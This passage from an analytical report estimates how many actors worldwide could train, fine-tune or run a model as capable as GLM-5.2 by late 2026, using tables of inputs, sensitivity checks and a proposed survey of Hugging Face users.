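Iraq is also an example of the opposite mistake. Inspectors were absent from late 1998 to 2002, and satellite images could not settle whether the weapons program had restarted. Baute writes that many people accepted worst-case guesses during this period. When inspectors returned, they found no evidence of a revived program, and investigations after the 2003 invasion did not contradict them. Where evidence on AI developers is missing, there may likewise be many hidden actors or almost none.

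### A range for each activity

The evidence gives rough ranges for how many actors worldwide, as of the end of 2026, could train, modify or run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 within six months. The calculation assumes that training such a model takes about 10^25 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The ranges include actors who rent computing power but leave out people who would first have to learn the necessary skills.

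| Activity | Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Known developers of models above 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| | Actual developers for each known one | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| | Other organizations that could pay $21 million for compute | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| | Share of those organizations with the right staff | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| | **Able to train** | **18** | **86** | **1,050** |
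| Modify | Accounts that have published a fine-tuned Qwen model | 12,000 | 25,000 | 61,000 |
| | Share able to fine-tune a model as large as GLM-5.2 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| | Able actors for each one that has published | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| | **Able to modify** | **1,200** | **50,000** | **1.5 million** |
| Run | Hugging Face users, 2025 | 13 million | 13 million | 13 million |
| | Share able to set up GLM-5.2 on a rented server | 1% | 5% | 20% |
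| | Adjustment for duplicate accounts and people not on the site | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| | **Able to run** | **65,000** | **650,000** | **5.2 million** |

The estimate for training is the number of known developers multiplied by the second input, plus the number of other organizations multiplied by the share with the right staff. Each of the other two estimates is the product of its three inputs.

Only some of these inputs come from data. The 13 developers come from Epoch AI's lists, and the factor of 4 comes from its warning about how many models it may miss well below the frontier. The number of publishing accounts is based on the roughly 123,000 fine-tuned Qwen models and an assumption that each account has released between two and ten of them. The number of organizations with enough money, the shares of people with particular skills, and the adjustments for unpublished work and duplicate accounts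 are guesses.

The inputs are unlikely to all be at their low values or all at their high values. If their errors are independent, and each input's low and high values mark the ends of a 90% range, the ranges narrow to about 35 to 475 actors for training, 5,000 to 390,000 for modifying and 110,000 to 3 million for running. These ranges would be too narrow if the guesses share a bias, such as overestimating how many people have technical skills.

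Changing one input at a time, with the others at their middle values, shows which matters most.

| Activity | Input with the largest effect | Result at its low value | Result at its high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Share of organizations with the right staff | 41 | 326 |
| Modify | Able actors for each one that has published | 10,000 | 250,000 |
| Run | Share of users able to set up the model | 130,000 | 2.6 million |

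By comparison, changing the assumed number of developers Epoch AI has missed moves the training estimate only from 73 to 112. Better model databases would therefore narrow the range much less than better information about staff would. The estimate for modifying depends most on the number of people who could fine-tune a large model but have never published one, and the estimate for running depends most on ordinary technical skill.

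Researchers could measure that skill directly by giving 1,000 randomly chosen Hugging Face users a rented server and a day to get GLM-5.2 working. If 5% succeeded, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points, whereas the current guess ranges from 1 to 20%. People who accept the invitation may be more skilled than those who ignore it, so the researchers would also need to follow up with some who didn't reply.
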